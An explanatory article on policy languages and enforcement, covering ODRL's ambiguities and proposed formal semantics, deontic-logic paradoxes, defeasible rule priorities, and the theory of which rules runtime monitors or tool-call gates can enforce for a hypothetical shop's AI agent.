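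Duties that fall due later raise a different problem. A hospital might let a researcher collect personal data on condition that she deletes them within a month. ODRL describes a duty attached to a permission as a precondition, so she would have to delete the data before collecting them. Perhaps she only has to agree beforehand to delete them, but the standard doesn't define such an agreement.

ODRL 2.2 also doesn't let a policy's author set a default rule, so the licence doesn't settle whether Billie may copy the song to her phone. For now, Bonatti and colleagues assume a closed default, which refuses any action without a permission. Under that default, the ODRL conflict setting that lets permissions override prohibitions is useless, because no prohibition ever changes an answer.

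Under a closed default, Billie would also break the licence by paying, because it permits only playing the song. Bonatti and colleagues avoid this problem by treating any action that a policy requires as compliant with that policy. But ODRL has no way to state which actions a policy governs, so the song licence, taken literally, would even prohibit Billie from printing a letter. ODRL also has no way to state what happens when two policies overlap, as they would if her bank's policy forbade the payment that the licence requires.

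Rules about location are also hard to enforce, because ODRL doesn't make clear whose or what location counts. *Towards ODRL 3.0* (Termont, Slabbinck et al., 2026) gives the example of a band that wants to stop people downloading its songs in the United States. The band can attach ODRL's location term to the download, the user or the whole rule. If the term is attached to the download, it could refer to the location of the listener's device, the internet provider or the server. If it is attached to the user, it might cover American citizens abroad, or only people who are in the country when the download starts. The standard defines the term in one English sentence, which is too little for a programmer, let alone a program, to work from.

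### Attempts at a formal semantics

The obvious remedy is to define mathematically what each policy means. In *Towards a Formal Semantics of the Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL 2.2)* (Bonatti, Fornara and Harth, 2025), the authors represent events as a trace, a sequence of states *S*₁, *S*₂, *S*₃ and so on, in order of time. Each state records the time, the actions that occur then and other relevant facts. If Billie plays the song in state *S*ᵢ, she complies with the licence when two things are true:

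1. The play meets the permission's other terms, such as the right song and the right person.
2. For every duty, there is some *j* ≤ *i* such that an action in *S*ⱼ fulfils it.

Suppose Billie pays in *S*₁ and plays the song in *S*₂ and *S*₃. Both plays comply, because *j* = 1 works for each. Under this definition, one payment therefore covers repeated plays. A pay-per-play version would have to match each play with a different payment.

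The definition covers permissions, prohibitions, duties and remedies, but not conditions that depend on a count, such as "play up to ten times". Its advantage is that a gate and an auditor can both use it. A gate adds the requested action to the trace and allows the action only if the longer trace complies, so an auditor who applies the same definition to the log will never overturn the gate's decision.

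That rule works badly with standing obligations, though, because a trace complies only if it already contains an action that fulfils each one. If a policy let a company read a report and also obliged it to pay 500 euros by the end of the month, a gate that followed this definition of compliance would refuse access until the company had paid.

*Evaluation and Comparison Semantics for ODRL* (Salas, Pareti and colleagues, 2025) translates policies into database queries. Events are stored as rows in a table, with columns such as time, action and person. For Billie's licence, the query returns any play with no payment at or before the same time, and each result is a violation. As in the definition by Bonatti and colleagues, one payment covers every later play, and anything not permitted is prohibited. The translation also handles remedies for breaking a prohibition, which deontic logic has long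 studied.

If a value is missing from the table, every condition that refers to it fails. A ban on reading books over 250 pages therefore doesn't apply to a book whose length nobody recorded. Cedar can skip a prohibition in much the same way.

The W3C community group that maintains ODRL has taken a less mathematical approach. Its draft describes in English what an evaluator should do and works through examples in tables. The evaluator receives a policy, a description of the "state of the world" (who has paid, what day it is), a request and optionally a default rule. It should return an evaluation report, but the draft's section on that report still reads "Pending to be written". Termont and colleagues object that the draft describes the possible results without giving an algorithm for reaching them. They also think ODRL needs a counterpart to XACML's attribute source, which looks up facts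 for the decision point.

These proposals have clarified a good deal, but none is part of the standard. A developer who follows W3C's draft and one who follows Salas and colleagues could still give different answers about Billie's Tuesday.

### Why comparing policies is harder

Companies that exchange data also use ODRL. A provider publishes its terms as an offer, a customer sends its intended uses as a request, and software has to work out whether the two are compatible before the provider shares any data.

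To evaluate a policy, software checks it against one record of events. To compare two policies, it has to consider every record that could exist. Salas and colleagues treat a request as acceptable if, for every possible state of the world ω:

request(ω) is true ⇒ offer(ω) is true

In other words, nothing the customer could do within its request would violate the offer. Software can't test every state, so it has to reason about the rules themselves. More than twenty years ago, Pucella and Weissman's *A Formal Foundation for ODRL* proved that even deciding whether a set of ODRL statements implies a particular permission is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

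People can also write the same policy in many ways. *ODRL Policy Comparison Through Normalisation* (Salas, Pareti and Konstantinidis, 2026) gives the example of an offer open to people aged over 18 and up to 33, or over 33 and under 65, and a request covering ages between 21 and 45. The offer includes all of those ages, but a program that compares the request with each half of the offer separately will find that it fits in neither.

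They solve this by cutting both policies at every number that appears in either. The request becomes three pieces: between 21 and 33, exactly 33, and between 33 and 45. The offer becomes seven pieces, including the same three. The program then only has to look for matching pieces.

The number of rules in the rewritten policy can grow exponentially with the number of attributes, such as age, date and location. If five attributes were each split into seven pieces, the policy could contain 7⁵, or 16,807, rules. The method also leaves out duties, so it can't compare Billie's licence with another one unless somebody rewrites the payment as an ordinary condition. Cedar's designers made comparison practical by leaving features out of the language from the start, whereas ODRL's researchers have to find a manageable part of a language that people already use.

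Mustafa, Collarana and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Semantics and Foundational Grounding for Comparable ODRL Policies in Dataspace*, describe the difficulty at a network of German libraries, archives and museums. If the Bavarian State Library offers a 3D scan of a manuscript with size limits of 1,920, 1,080 and 50, ODRL can't express which number is the width, height or depth. Conflicts between time limits can be harder to see. If one policy specifies exactly thirty days of metered use and another allows at most ten days from start to finish, a program will notice the conflict only if it knows that metered time can't exceed elapsed time. Mustafa and colleagues want software to return "Unknown" when one policy restricts something that the other leaves open, so that a person or a later negotiation can settle it.

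### After the data have left

The German network is a data space, in which organisations exchange data directly under shared rules. Each participant runs a program called a connector, which compares policies and allows, blocks or defers a transfer.

While the provider still holds the data, enforcement resembles ordinary access control. Salvachúa and Muñoz (2026), in *An ODRL Profile to join them all for Data Spaces*, plan to translate the access rules into the commands that extract the data, so that the extraction leaves out records the customer isn't allowed to see. For a live stream, the software would filter the data as it sends them.

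Once the customer has the data, the terms concern what happens on the customer's own computers. The customer may have agreed to anonymise the records before using them, not to share them with third parties, and to erase every copy at the end. Salvachúa and Muñoz say their work on such terms is ongoing, and they propose building a detector for the customer's environment.

A detector can monitor only the machines it runs on. If an employee copies the data to a private laptop, the log won't show it. Salas and colleagues assume that anything missing from the log didn't happen. This rule is practical for software, but it counts an unrecorded violation as compliance. Deletion is also hard to verify, because a log entry for one deleted file doesn't rule out a second copy.

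The label could release the song only through its own player, which would check for payment each time the song is played. A company that buys data to analyse with its own software is unlikely to accept such a restriction. Software can therefore enforce only part of some ODRL policies. The provider's connector can block a forbidden transfer, but deleting the data is up to the customer, who is bound by a contract and subject to audits that may miss violations.

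### Who uses it

Data spaces have become ODRL's most prominent use. *ODRL Open Issues* (Rodríguez-Doncel, Fornara and Cimmino, 2026) credits the growth of data spaces, promoted by the European associations Gaia-X and IDSA, with bringing ODRL into real data exchanges. UPCAST, a research project on data marketplaces, uses Salas and colleagues' comparison software.

Financial firms buy and resell large amounts of market data under complicated licences, and some want those licences in a form that software can read. Minutes of the community group's December 2025 meeting (W3C, 2025) mention market data, which has a separate W3C group, as an example of an industry with concrete uses for ODRL. J.P. Morgan presented at W3C's ODRL workshop in July 2026.

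News agencies have tried for longer to make their terms machine-readable, with mixed results. According to IPTC, the news industry's technical standards body, the effort began about twenty years ago with the Automated Content Access Protocol (ACAP), a format for publishers' terms. IPTC and its partners later rebuilt ACAP on ODRL as RightsML, which is now an ODRL profile. IPTC also offers a tool that generates RightsML, so people needn't write it by hand. Some agencies use RightsML, but AP, Reuters and dpa, three of the largest, still state their terms in ordinary text.

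Written terms are enough as long as an editor reads them before publishing a photograph, and they avoid the work of encoding every restriction. ODRL's notation doesn't help its case. A slide by Salvachúa and Muñoz warns that its usual form is "NOT for normal Humans", and they propose a shorter one with arrows:

`DataOwnerX -> Permit -> Action(Read) -> Asset(Report_2026) -> Condition(<= "2026-12-31")`

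This is far easier to read than Billie's licence, but a shorter notation wouldn't settle whether she has to pay twice.

Iannella, who co-chairs the community group, says the next version will have succeeded if organisations in several sectors use ODRL in production, "not just in research projects or standards discussions". So he evidently doesn't think ODRL has fully achieved this yet.

### The plan for ODRL 3

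W3C held the workshop in London on 20 and 21 July 2026 to plan that version. Rigo Wenning, the former P3P editor, sent the invitation, W3C's *Call for Participation* (2026), which listed enforcement while software is running among the remaining challenges. According to W3C's *Workshop Agenda* (2026), the sessions ranged from music and news to banking and research data.

For the workshop, Rodríguez-Doncel and colleagues used a language model to help them review 22 research papers, 155 GitHub issues filed by users and 713 messages from ODRL's mailing list. They drew up more than 30 requirements and consider an official formal semantics the crucial one. Their list also includes a closed default, a standard test suite, a term for AI training and a way for a person to delegate limited rights to an AI agent. They don't expect ODRL 3 to satisfy every request, because some conflict.

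Researchers disagree somewhat about how much of ODRL has to change. Iannella calls the existing model "sound and robust" and wants to add a semantic model to it. Termont and colleagues would also change the model itself. In one of their examples, a music distributor wants to let artists remix or cover a recording, but not both. If the distributor lists the two actions in one prohibition, ODRL treats them as separate bans, so an artist may do neither. A formal semantics would define that result precisely, but it would not give the distributor the rule it wanted.

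The timetable for a new working group has already slipped. According to W3C's *Meeting* (2026), the minutes of a community group call on 1 June, the group was due to be active by October and hold its first meeting in Dublin. At the workshop seven weeks later, Iannella proposed that it run from January 2027 to December 2028, with only a draft of its charter ready for Dublin. On that schedule, organisations will have to settle ODRL's ambiguities among themselves for about two more years.

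Iannella proposes official mappings from ODRL to languages such as Cedar and OPA's Rego, so that organisations can exchange terms in ODRL and keep their own systems for making decisions. That would give ODRL the working engines it lacks. But whoever wrote the mapping for Billie's licence would have to decide whether one payment is enough, and Cedar would need data from the music player showing whether she had paid.

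## What does deontic logic show about obligations and exceptions?

ODRL's permissions, prohibitions and duties are also the subject of deontic logic, the branch of logic that studies "ought" and "may". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), Islamic thinkers were comparing obligation with necessity, and permission with possibility, by the tenth century. In *Introduction*, McNamara and Prakken trace the modern field to a 1951 paper by the philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright.

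Deontic logicians ask what follows from a set of rules. This is hardest to work out when someone has already broken a rule or when a rule has an exception. The shop's agent faces both problems. Rule 4, on reporting leaks, applies only after the agent has broken rule 3, the ban on sending customer data outside the company. Rule 3 also needs an exception so that the agent can email a customer her own order number.

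### Standard deontic logic

The best-known system, standard deontic logic, adds one operator, O, to ordinary logic. If *p* stands for "the agent reports the leak", then O*p* means that the agent ought to report it. Permission and prohibition are abbreviations, with ¬ for "not":

- P*p* is short for ¬O¬*p*. The agent may report the leak if it has no duty not to.
- F*p* is short for O¬*p*. The agent must not report the leak if it has a duty not to.

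Three principles govern O:

1. O(*p* → *q*) → (O*p* → O*q*). If "when *p*, then *q*" ought to hold, and *p* ought to hold, then *q* ought to hold too.
2. O*p* → ¬O¬*p*. Nobody has a duty to do something and also a duty not to do it.
3. If *p* is a logical truth, then O*p*.

The third is mostly a technical convenience, but together with the first it has an important consequence called inheritance: if *p* logically implies *q*, then O*p* implies O*q*.

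Logicians interpret these formulas by imagining all the ways the world could be and picking out the ideal ones, in which everybody does what they ought to. O*p* is true if *p* holds in every ideal world, and P*p* is true if *p* holds in at least one. The real world may not be ideal, so O*p* can be true while *p* is false. OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), a standard for writing legal rules in XML, likewise allows for norms being broken. Breaking a norm produces a violation, which other norms can then deal with, rather than the contradiction that would come from breaking an ordinary logical constraint.

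In this logic every action is obligatory, forbidden or optional, with no separate category for actions the rules never mention. An action is permitted if it isn't prohibited, much as under an open default. OASIS calls this weak permission. A strong permission is one that a rule grants explicitly, as a "U-turn permitted" sign does at a traffic light. Under a closed default like Cedar's, an action is allowed only if it has a strong permission.

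### A leak and a breach report

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle that standard deontic logic couldn't handle. His example was a man who ought to go and help his neighbours, and who ought to tell them he is coming only if he goes. The shop's rules can take the same form. Suppose the security team treats every breach report as an emergency, so the shop doesn't want reports of leaks that never happened. Write *s* for "the agent sends customer data outside" and *r* for "the agent files a breach report", and leave out the 24-hour deadline:

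| | Statement | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent ought not to send data | O¬*s* |
| 2 | It ought to be that, if the agent sends no data, it files no report | O(¬*s* → ¬*r*) |
| 3 | If the agent sends data, it ought to file a report | *s* → O*r* |
| 4 | The agent sends data | *s* |

Any company could have these rules and this problem. But in standard deontic logic, they lead to a contradiction in four steps:

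5. O¬*s* → O¬*r* (from 2, by the first principle)
6. O¬*r* (from 1 and 5)
7. O*r* (from 3 and 4)
8. ¬O¬*r* (from 7, by the second principle)

Lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. The agent ought to file a report and also ought not to. Since anything follows from a contradiction in classical logic, the agent also ought to refund every customer. Dropping the second principle wouldn't help, because under the other two, conflicting duties combine into a duty to do the impossible, which implies a duty to do anything at all.

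In statement 2, O covers the whole conditional, while in statement 3 it covers only the second half. Writing both the same way removes the contradiction but creates another problem.

If O covers the whole conditional in both, statement 3 becomes O(*s* → *r*), which already follows from statement 1. When the agent sends nothing, "if it sends data, it files a report" is trivially true, so by inheritance it ought to be true. By the same reasoning, the shop would also have the rule "if it sends data, it deletes the logs". After a leak, line 7 no longer follows but line 6 still does, so the agent has a duty not to report the leak.

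If O covers only the second half in both, statement 2 becomes ¬*s* → O¬*r*. The leak alone makes statement 2 true, because ordinary logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, so the rule against false alarms no longer adds anything. The agent still gets the right instruction, since O*r* follows and O¬*r* doesn't.

Even this version fails with a slightly different rule. Suppose the rule is that if the agent does send data outside, it ought to send encrypted data. Sending encrypted data is a way of sending data, so by inheritance the agent has a duty to send data, which contradicts statement 1. In James Forrester's original version of this puzzle, from 1984, the rule is that if a man does murder someone, he ought to do it gently.

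*Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) attributes standard deontic logic's trouble with violated obligations to its division of worlds into ideal and non-ideal. In an ideal world, an agent leaks no data, so ideal worlds offer no guidance on what to do after a leak. A world in which the agent leaks data and reports it is non-ideal, and so is one in which it leaks data and keeps quiet, so the logic cannot rank the first above the second.

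### Duties and permissions with "or"

Inheritance causes another problem, which Alf Ross pointed out in 1941. "The agent reports the leak" implies "the agent reports the leak or deletes the logs", so a duty to do the first implies a duty to do the second. The agent could fulfil that second duty by deleting the logs. Ross's own example was a duty to post a letter, which implies a duty to post it or burn it. Some logicians see no paradox here, because nobody who knew of the stronger duty would bother to state the weaker one. But compliance software that derived such duties and counted how many were met would give the agent credit for deleting the logs.

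"Or" also causes problems in permissions. If a manager tells the agent that it may offer a refund or a replacement, she normally means that it can choose. In standard deontic logic, P(*a* or *b*) guarantees only that at least one of the two is permissible. Logicians call the manager's reading free-choice permission, and adding it as a principle would make any permission imply every other. P*a* already implies P(*a* or *b*), so permission to offer a refund would imply permission to offer a refund or email the customer list to an advertiser, and therefore permission to email the list. A policy author can avoid the problem by writing a separate permission for each option.

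### Ranking the worlds

One way to repair the logic is to rank all the worlds from best to worst. Duties then take a condition. O(*q* | *p*) means that, given *p*, it ought to be that *q*, and it is true if *q* holds in all the best worlds where *p* holds. Logicians call this dyadic obligation. The shop might rank the possibilities like this:

| Rank | Agent sends data | Agent files a report |
|---|---|---|
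| 1 | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | No |

The agent sends nothing in the best worlds overall, so O¬*s* is true. The best worlds without a leak have no report, so O(¬*r* | ¬*s*) is true. The best worlds with a leak have a report, so O(*r* | *s*) is true. All three rules now hold together, and none follows from the others or from the leak. The encryption rule also works, because an encrypted leak can rank above an unencrypted one but below no leak.

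It is less clear how to turn a conditional duty into an instruction. Two inferences look reasonable:

- **Factual detachment:** the agent has sent data, and given that it sends data it ought to report, so it ought to report.
- **Deontic detachment:** the agent ought to send nothing, and given that it sends nothing it ought not to report, so it ought not to report.

Accepting both factual and deontic detachment brings the contradiction back. The ranking supports only deontic detachment, since the best worlds overall contain no report, whatever the agent has done. Logicians who favour this approach often add a restricted form of factual detachment, which applies only once the condition holds and nobody can change that. After the email has left the server, the agent ought to report the leak. Before that, an agent about to leak data can't conclude that it ought to send the data encrypted, because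 it can still send nothing.

### Priorities among rules

Ranking every possible situation would be impractical for a shop with dozens of rules. In defeasible deontic logic, the policy's author ranks the rules instead. A defeasible rule's conclusion normally holds when its conditions do, but other rules can defeat it. The logic also has strict rules, which allow no exceptions, and "defeaters", which can block a conclusion but can't establish one.

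Here is the shop's ban on sending customer data, with an exception for emails to the customer herself. A third rule withdraws the exception if a fraudster may have taken over her account:

```
r1: customer_data                              => FORBIDDEN send
r2: customer_data, recipient_is_that_customer  => PERMITTED send
r3: customer_data, account_may_be_hijacked     => FORBIDDEN send

r2 > r1
r3 > r2
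```

To establish a conclusion, a program takes three steps:

1. It finds a rule for the conclusion whose conditions are true.
2. It finds every rule for the opposite conclusion whose conditions are true.
3. It checks that each of those opposing rules ranks below some applicable rule for the conclusion.

These are the results for three emails:

| Email | Rules that apply | Result |
|---|---|---|
| To an advertiser | r1 | Forbidden |
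| To the customer about her order | r1, r2 | Permitted, because r2 outranks r1 |
| To the customer, whose account may be hijacked | r1, r2, r3 | Forbidden, because r3 outranks r2 |

Without the line `r2 > r1`, the program would draw neither conclusion about the second email. Governatori and Mullins, in *Deontic Closure and Conflict in Legal Reasoning*, consider a similar tie between a rule that requires an action and one that requires its opposite. The tie could mean that both the action and its opposite are permissible, that neither is, or that the rules have a gap. They reject the second reading, under which a person would act illegally whatever she did. A tool-call gate would still need a default rule for such ties.

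In Cedar, the shop would have to write this exception into the prohibition itself. With priorities, somebody can add an exception later without changing the original rule, which is how laws and company policies tend to grow. But nobody can tell what r1 forbids without also reading every rule that outranks it. Software also can't be trusted to work out the priorities. Lawyers often let the more specific rule prevail, but OASIS notes that a local council's regulation may be more specific than a constitutional norm and still not override it.

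Defeasible deontic logic can also handle the breach report, by listing duties in order:

`r1: customer_data => FORBIDDEN send, OBLIGATORY report`

The duty to report takes effect only if the agent violates the prohibition. Statement 3 required a report whenever the agent sent data, which would make the agent file a breach report after emailing a customer her own order number. With the ordered list, r2 lifts the prohibition for that email, so there is no violation to report. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, makes the same point about privacy law. An organisation that must destroy information it collected illegally shouldn't have to destroy what it collected with a court's permission.

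### From logic to software

The best-known attempt to turn a law into a program hardly involved obligations. In the summer of 1983, a student named Fariba Sadri translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logical rules, without expert legal help. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the resulting Prolog program. To find out whether Peter was a British citizen, for example, the user answered questions such as when and where he was born and who his father was. The program then worked out the answer and could explain how it had reached it.

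The program handled exceptions through "negation as failure". If it couldn't show that an exception applied to Peter, it proceeded as if none did. This method was harder to apply to abandoned babies, who count as children of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". Such a baby is a citizen because nobody knows who the parents are. If the parents turn up and neither qualifies, that conclusion no longer holds, and Sergot and colleagues noticed that the Act made no provision for this.

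For vague conditions such as good character, the program gave a qualified answer, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Software could treat the shop's rule 5 the same way, by checking the other conditions for a fee waiver and leaving a person to decide whether the customer's reason is good.

The program could do without an operator for "ought" because most of the Act defines who is a citizen. The parts the team left out dealt mainly with amendments to other laws, offences and ministerial discretion. By December 1983, about 150 of the roughly 500 rules were running on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory. The team demonstrated the program to Home Office officials but never intended to make it fully functional. As the team added rules, even small changes could mean restructuring many of them.

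LegalRuleML covers much of what that program omitted. It can express duties, prohibitions, priorities, and penalties that change over time, so that software can apply the fine in force on the day of an offence. But it leaves whoever writes a rule to specify what kind of duty the rule imposes, such as doing something once within a period or keeping something up throughout it. Before the final vote on the standard, OASIS (2021) listed four statements of use, from one researcher and three research institutions, each of which employed one of the standard's editors. One statement also involved the Scottish Government's Parliamentary Counsel Office, but the four together are thin evidence of adoption beyond the people who designed the standard.

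Researchers have also applied these ideas to business. *ICT Support for Regulatory Compliance of Business Processes* (Governatori, 2013) reports on the development and evaluation of Regorous, a tool that checks whether a company's processes comply with regulations. The work of preparing the rules is a serious obstacle for any such tool. According to OASIS, existing methods start with a "legal knowledge engineer", who extracts the norms from a text and chooses their logical form. Judges may also interpret the same text in conflicting ways.

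Two policy languages from the early 2000s applied deontic concepts to software agents. In KAoS, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, a policy could permit an action, forbid it, require it or waive a requirement. Rei, which Lalana Kagal and colleagues developed at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, had the same four kinds of rule and also let one agent delegate a permission to another. Both used priorities to settle conflicts. KAoS included software that could block an agent's action, while Rei's engine answered queries about policies and left enforcement to other programs. Research projects for the US military used KAoS, but neither language became an industry standard. One likely reason is that few companies then had autonomous agents to govern.

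### Whether practical languages can ignore the paradoxes

A programmer might reasonably think that none of these puzzles matters in practice. Cedar could never turn a duty to report a leak into a duty to report it or delete the logs, because it has no duties, only answers to requests. A program that implements the shop's reporting rules as ordinary if-statements also gives the right answer after a leak, even though a logician would object that one of the rules has become redundant.

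Governatori shows how a practical notation can still go wrong. His example is a fictional privacy act, based on Australian law, with three rules:

- An organisation must not collect personal information without a court order.
- If it does so anyway, it can make up for the violation by destroying the information before looking at it.
- It must not collect medical information unless it has permission to collect personal information.

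A company without a court order collects personal and medical information and then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it makes up for the first violation, which was collecting it. But the company never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was illegal. About a dozen legal professionals, including judges and law professors, agreed on this without hesitation.

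Governatori then wrote the act in linear temporal logic, a notation that engineers use to check sequences of events, and in this version the company counted as compliant. The notation has no operator for permission, so he used the nearest equivalent, "happens at some point". The company broke a rule by collecting personal information, but because the collection did happen at some point, the formulas treated it as permitted, and the ban on medical information no longer applied.

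He concedes that this is only one way to write the act, and a naive one. But an engineer without training in deontic logic might well choose it, and the program would give no warning that anything was wrong.

The programmer's view holds for the shop's first two rules, which only permit or refuse a refund, but it fails for rule 4. To apply that rule correctly, software needs information about whether the agent was allowed to send the data, and a log of only what the agent sent doesn't include that.

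Developers can test for some of these mistakes. *Automated Reasoning in Deontic Logic* (2014) uses a theorem prover to check different formal versions of a set of rules like Chisholm's, about theft and punishment, for contradictions and redundant rules. Such a test would have caught the conflict between the shop's reporting rules before any data leaked, if someone had included a leak among the facts. It wouldn't have caught the error in Governatori's privacy act, where the formulas were consistent but gave the wrong answer.

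## Which rules can software enforce, and which can it only check afterwards?

Some clear and consistent rules are impossible for a program to enforce. For example, a tool-call gate can't make the shop's agent report a leak under rule 4, although anyone who reads the log afterwards can see whether the agent did. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out a limit on what one program can enforce by watching another, and later researchers refined it.

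### Monitors that can only stop a program

Schneider considered a monitor that sees each step a program is about to take and can halt the program before it takes that step. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. The monitor knows what the program has done so far but can't predict what it will do next. That restricts the rules it can enforce in three ways:

- The monitor sees a single run of the program, so each run must obey or break the rule by itself, whatever happens in other runs.
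- If a run breaks the rule now, the monitor can't let it continue in the hope that later steps will put things right, because the program might stop before then.
- The monitor has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is called a safety property. Formally, if Γ is the set of runs the rule allows, Γ is a safety property when, for every run σ outside Γ, there is a step *i* such that no continuation of σ's first *i* steps is in Γ. So every violation shows at a definite step, and nothing the program does later can repair it. "Never refund more than 200 dollars" is a safety property, but "Answer every complaint eventually" is not, because the agent could still answer a complaint however long it has waited.

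A monitor for "no sending after reading customer data" needs to remember only one fact:

```
has_read = false

before each tool call:
    if the call reads customer data:
        has_read = true
    if the call sends a message and has_read:
        halt the agent
```

Suppose the agent looks up a delivery price, reads a customer's address, then tries to email the courier. The monitor allows the first two calls and halts the agent before it sends the email. A tool-call gate would normally refuse the email and let the agent carry on, but according to Schneider, adding that option doesn't let a monitor enforce more rules.

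The monitor works only if its definition of "sends a message" is complete. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send messages, some of them buried deep in the system. For an agent, even a web search sends words to an outside company.

This monitor is also much stricter than rule 3, since it blocks every later message, even one without customer data. A monitor that enforces a stricter rule also enforces the looser one, and the extreme case is a monitor that allows nothing. Researchers therefore usually want a monitor to be sound, meaning it lets no violation through, and transparent, meaning it leaves compliant runs unchanged.

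### Holding actions back and adding new ones

*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful monitor, the edit automaton. It can suppress actions that the program attempts and insert actions that the program didn't attempt.

Suppose the agent must record every refund in the shop's accounts. This isn't a safety property, because the agent can always add a missing entry later. A monitor that can only halt the agent must either allow a refund that the agent may never record or refuse all refunds. An edit automaton could hold the refund back, tell the agent it had gone through, and release it once the agent tried to record the refund.

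With this technique, an edit automaton can enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. Roughly, a run that obeys such a rule keeps returning to points where the rule is satisfied, as a database returns to a consistent state after each completed transaction. Every safety property is a renewal property, but some useful rules are not, such as a rule that every refund must eventually be recorded. If refunds overlap so that at least one is always unrecorded, the run never reaches such a point. A monitor that had to release actions in their original order would then hold them all back forever, even if the agent eventually recorded every refund.

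Pretending that an action has happened also fails when the agent needs its real result. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor can't pretend to send an email and wait for the reply before deciding whether to send it. Similarly, if the accounts entry must include the bank's transaction number, the agent can't make the entry until the bank has paid.

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies the theory to agents whose tool calls can't be undone. It proves that a gate in front of such calls can't enforce the rule "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The gate can't reverse a payment it has allowed if no confirmation follows, and refusing the payment would also stop agents that would have confirmed it. Such a gate can enforce only safety properties, even if it can replace one call with another.

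### Clocks and deadlines

A rule that something must eventually happen becomes a safety property when it has a deadline, because a missed deadline can't be undone. A monitor may still be unable to enforce it. As Schneider noted, a monitor can't stop time, so halting a program won't keep it from missing a 100-second deadline. If the limit were 100 program steps instead, halting the program would prevent the violation.

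Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test. They distinguish controllable actions, which the monitor can prevent, from actions that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. Consider two rules:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for three minutes.
- The system must deliver an item within three minutes of each request.

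A monitor can enforce the login rule by refusing logins until it has counted enough ticks. It can't enforce the delivery rule, because a tick completes the violation and the monitor can't prevent ticks. Basin and colleagues prove that a halting monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: only a controllable action can cause a violation, a program can always determine whether the actions so far comply with the rule, and a system that has done nothing yet complies. They add that detecting violations is simpler than preventing them, since a monitor that only reports violations doesn't need to control the system.

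Some monitors can order actions as well as halt a program. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) describes one for European privacy law. An action is "suppressable" if the system requests the monitor's permission first, and "causable" if the system carries it out on the monitor's command. For example, a database can make deletion causable by accepting deletion commands from the monitor. The monitor can issue commands at any time, even without a prompt from the system.

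In their notation, with a time limit added, the shop's rule 4 might read:

```
ALWAYS (FORALL message.
    leak(message) IMPLIES
        EVENTUALLY[0, 24 hours] report(message))
```

The monitor could give the agent most of the day to file the report, then file it just before the deadline if the agent hasn't. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement*, by Hublet, Lima and colleagues, reports that poor performance and missing features have held back adoption of such monitors.

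Even a fast monitor needs a way to detect the leak. If the shop's gate had detected the customer data in a message, it would have blocked the message under rule 3. Rule 4 therefore matters mainly for leaks that the gate missed, and the monitor has to rely on another source for those, such as a customer's complaint. If the customer complains two days after the leak, the 24-hour deadline has already passed, unless the shop counts from when it discovers the leak.

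### The shop's five rules

The shop's rules place quite different demands on a monitor:

| Rule | What the monitor needs | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Refund up to $200 for unopened goods | The request and a reliable record of the goods' condition | Refuse other refunds |
| 2. Larger refunds need prior approval | A history of approvals | Refuse refunds without one |
| 3. Send no customer data outside | Tracking of where the data in each message came from | Refuse suspect messages, including some harmless ones |
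| 4. Report a leak within 24 hours | Knowledge of the leak, a clock and the power to file a report | File the report before the deadline |
| 5. Waive the fee for a good reason | Judgement | Limit the number of waivers and refer the reason to a person |

Rules 1 and 2 are safety properties, and the agent can break them only through a refund call, which the gate controls. Hublet and colleagues use a formula with the same structure as rule 2 to say that a user must consent before an application uses her data. Adapted to the shop, it becomes:

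```
ALWAYS (FORALL order, amount.
    (refund(order, amount) AND amount > 200)
        IMPLIES ONCE approval(order, amount))
```

`ONCE` means "now or at some earlier time". The formula also ties each approval to an order and an amount.

Rule 3 is hard to enforce because whether information has leaked depends on what the agent would have written if a customer's record had been different, and the monitor can check only what the agent did write. Suppose the agent tells a courier to use the side entrance. This message reveals nothing about the customer if the agent writes it for every parcel, but it reveals something about her health if the agent writes it only when a customer's record mentions a disability. Schneider therefore concludes that a ban on information flow isn't a safety property, and that monitors said to enforce such a ban actually enforce a stricter rule.

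Data-flow tracking is one such substitute. Software labels customer data when the agent reads it, copies the label to anything derived from it, and checks the labels on outgoing messages. If the label names the customer, the gate can let her receive her own order number. But a language model may draw on anything it has read, so to avoid missing a leak, the software would have to label everything the agent writes after opening a customer's record. The gate would then block the agent's instructions to the courier whether or not they revealed any customer data.

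Rule 5 needs the same split as the British Nationality Act program, which left vague conditions to a person. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a similar split in a program that audits logs against privacy laws. The program checks some conditions automatically, such as those about timing, and outputs the rest, such as those about purposes and beliefs, as a "residual policy" to be checked by other means.

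### Rules about purpose

Privacy rules often restrict why someone uses data. A US hospital, for example, may use a patient's record for treatment or billing, but not for every purpose. Such rules are difficult to check because the same action can serve different purposes. The shop's agent might read a customer's order history to settle her complaint or to choose advertisements for her, and the tool call would look the same.

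In *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2011) describe a physician who sends a patient's X-ray to his own private practice for analysis. He says he sent it for a diagnosis, but he also earns money from the referral. They propose that an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. An auditor can't observe the planning, but can work out the best plans for treatment and compare them with the logged actions.

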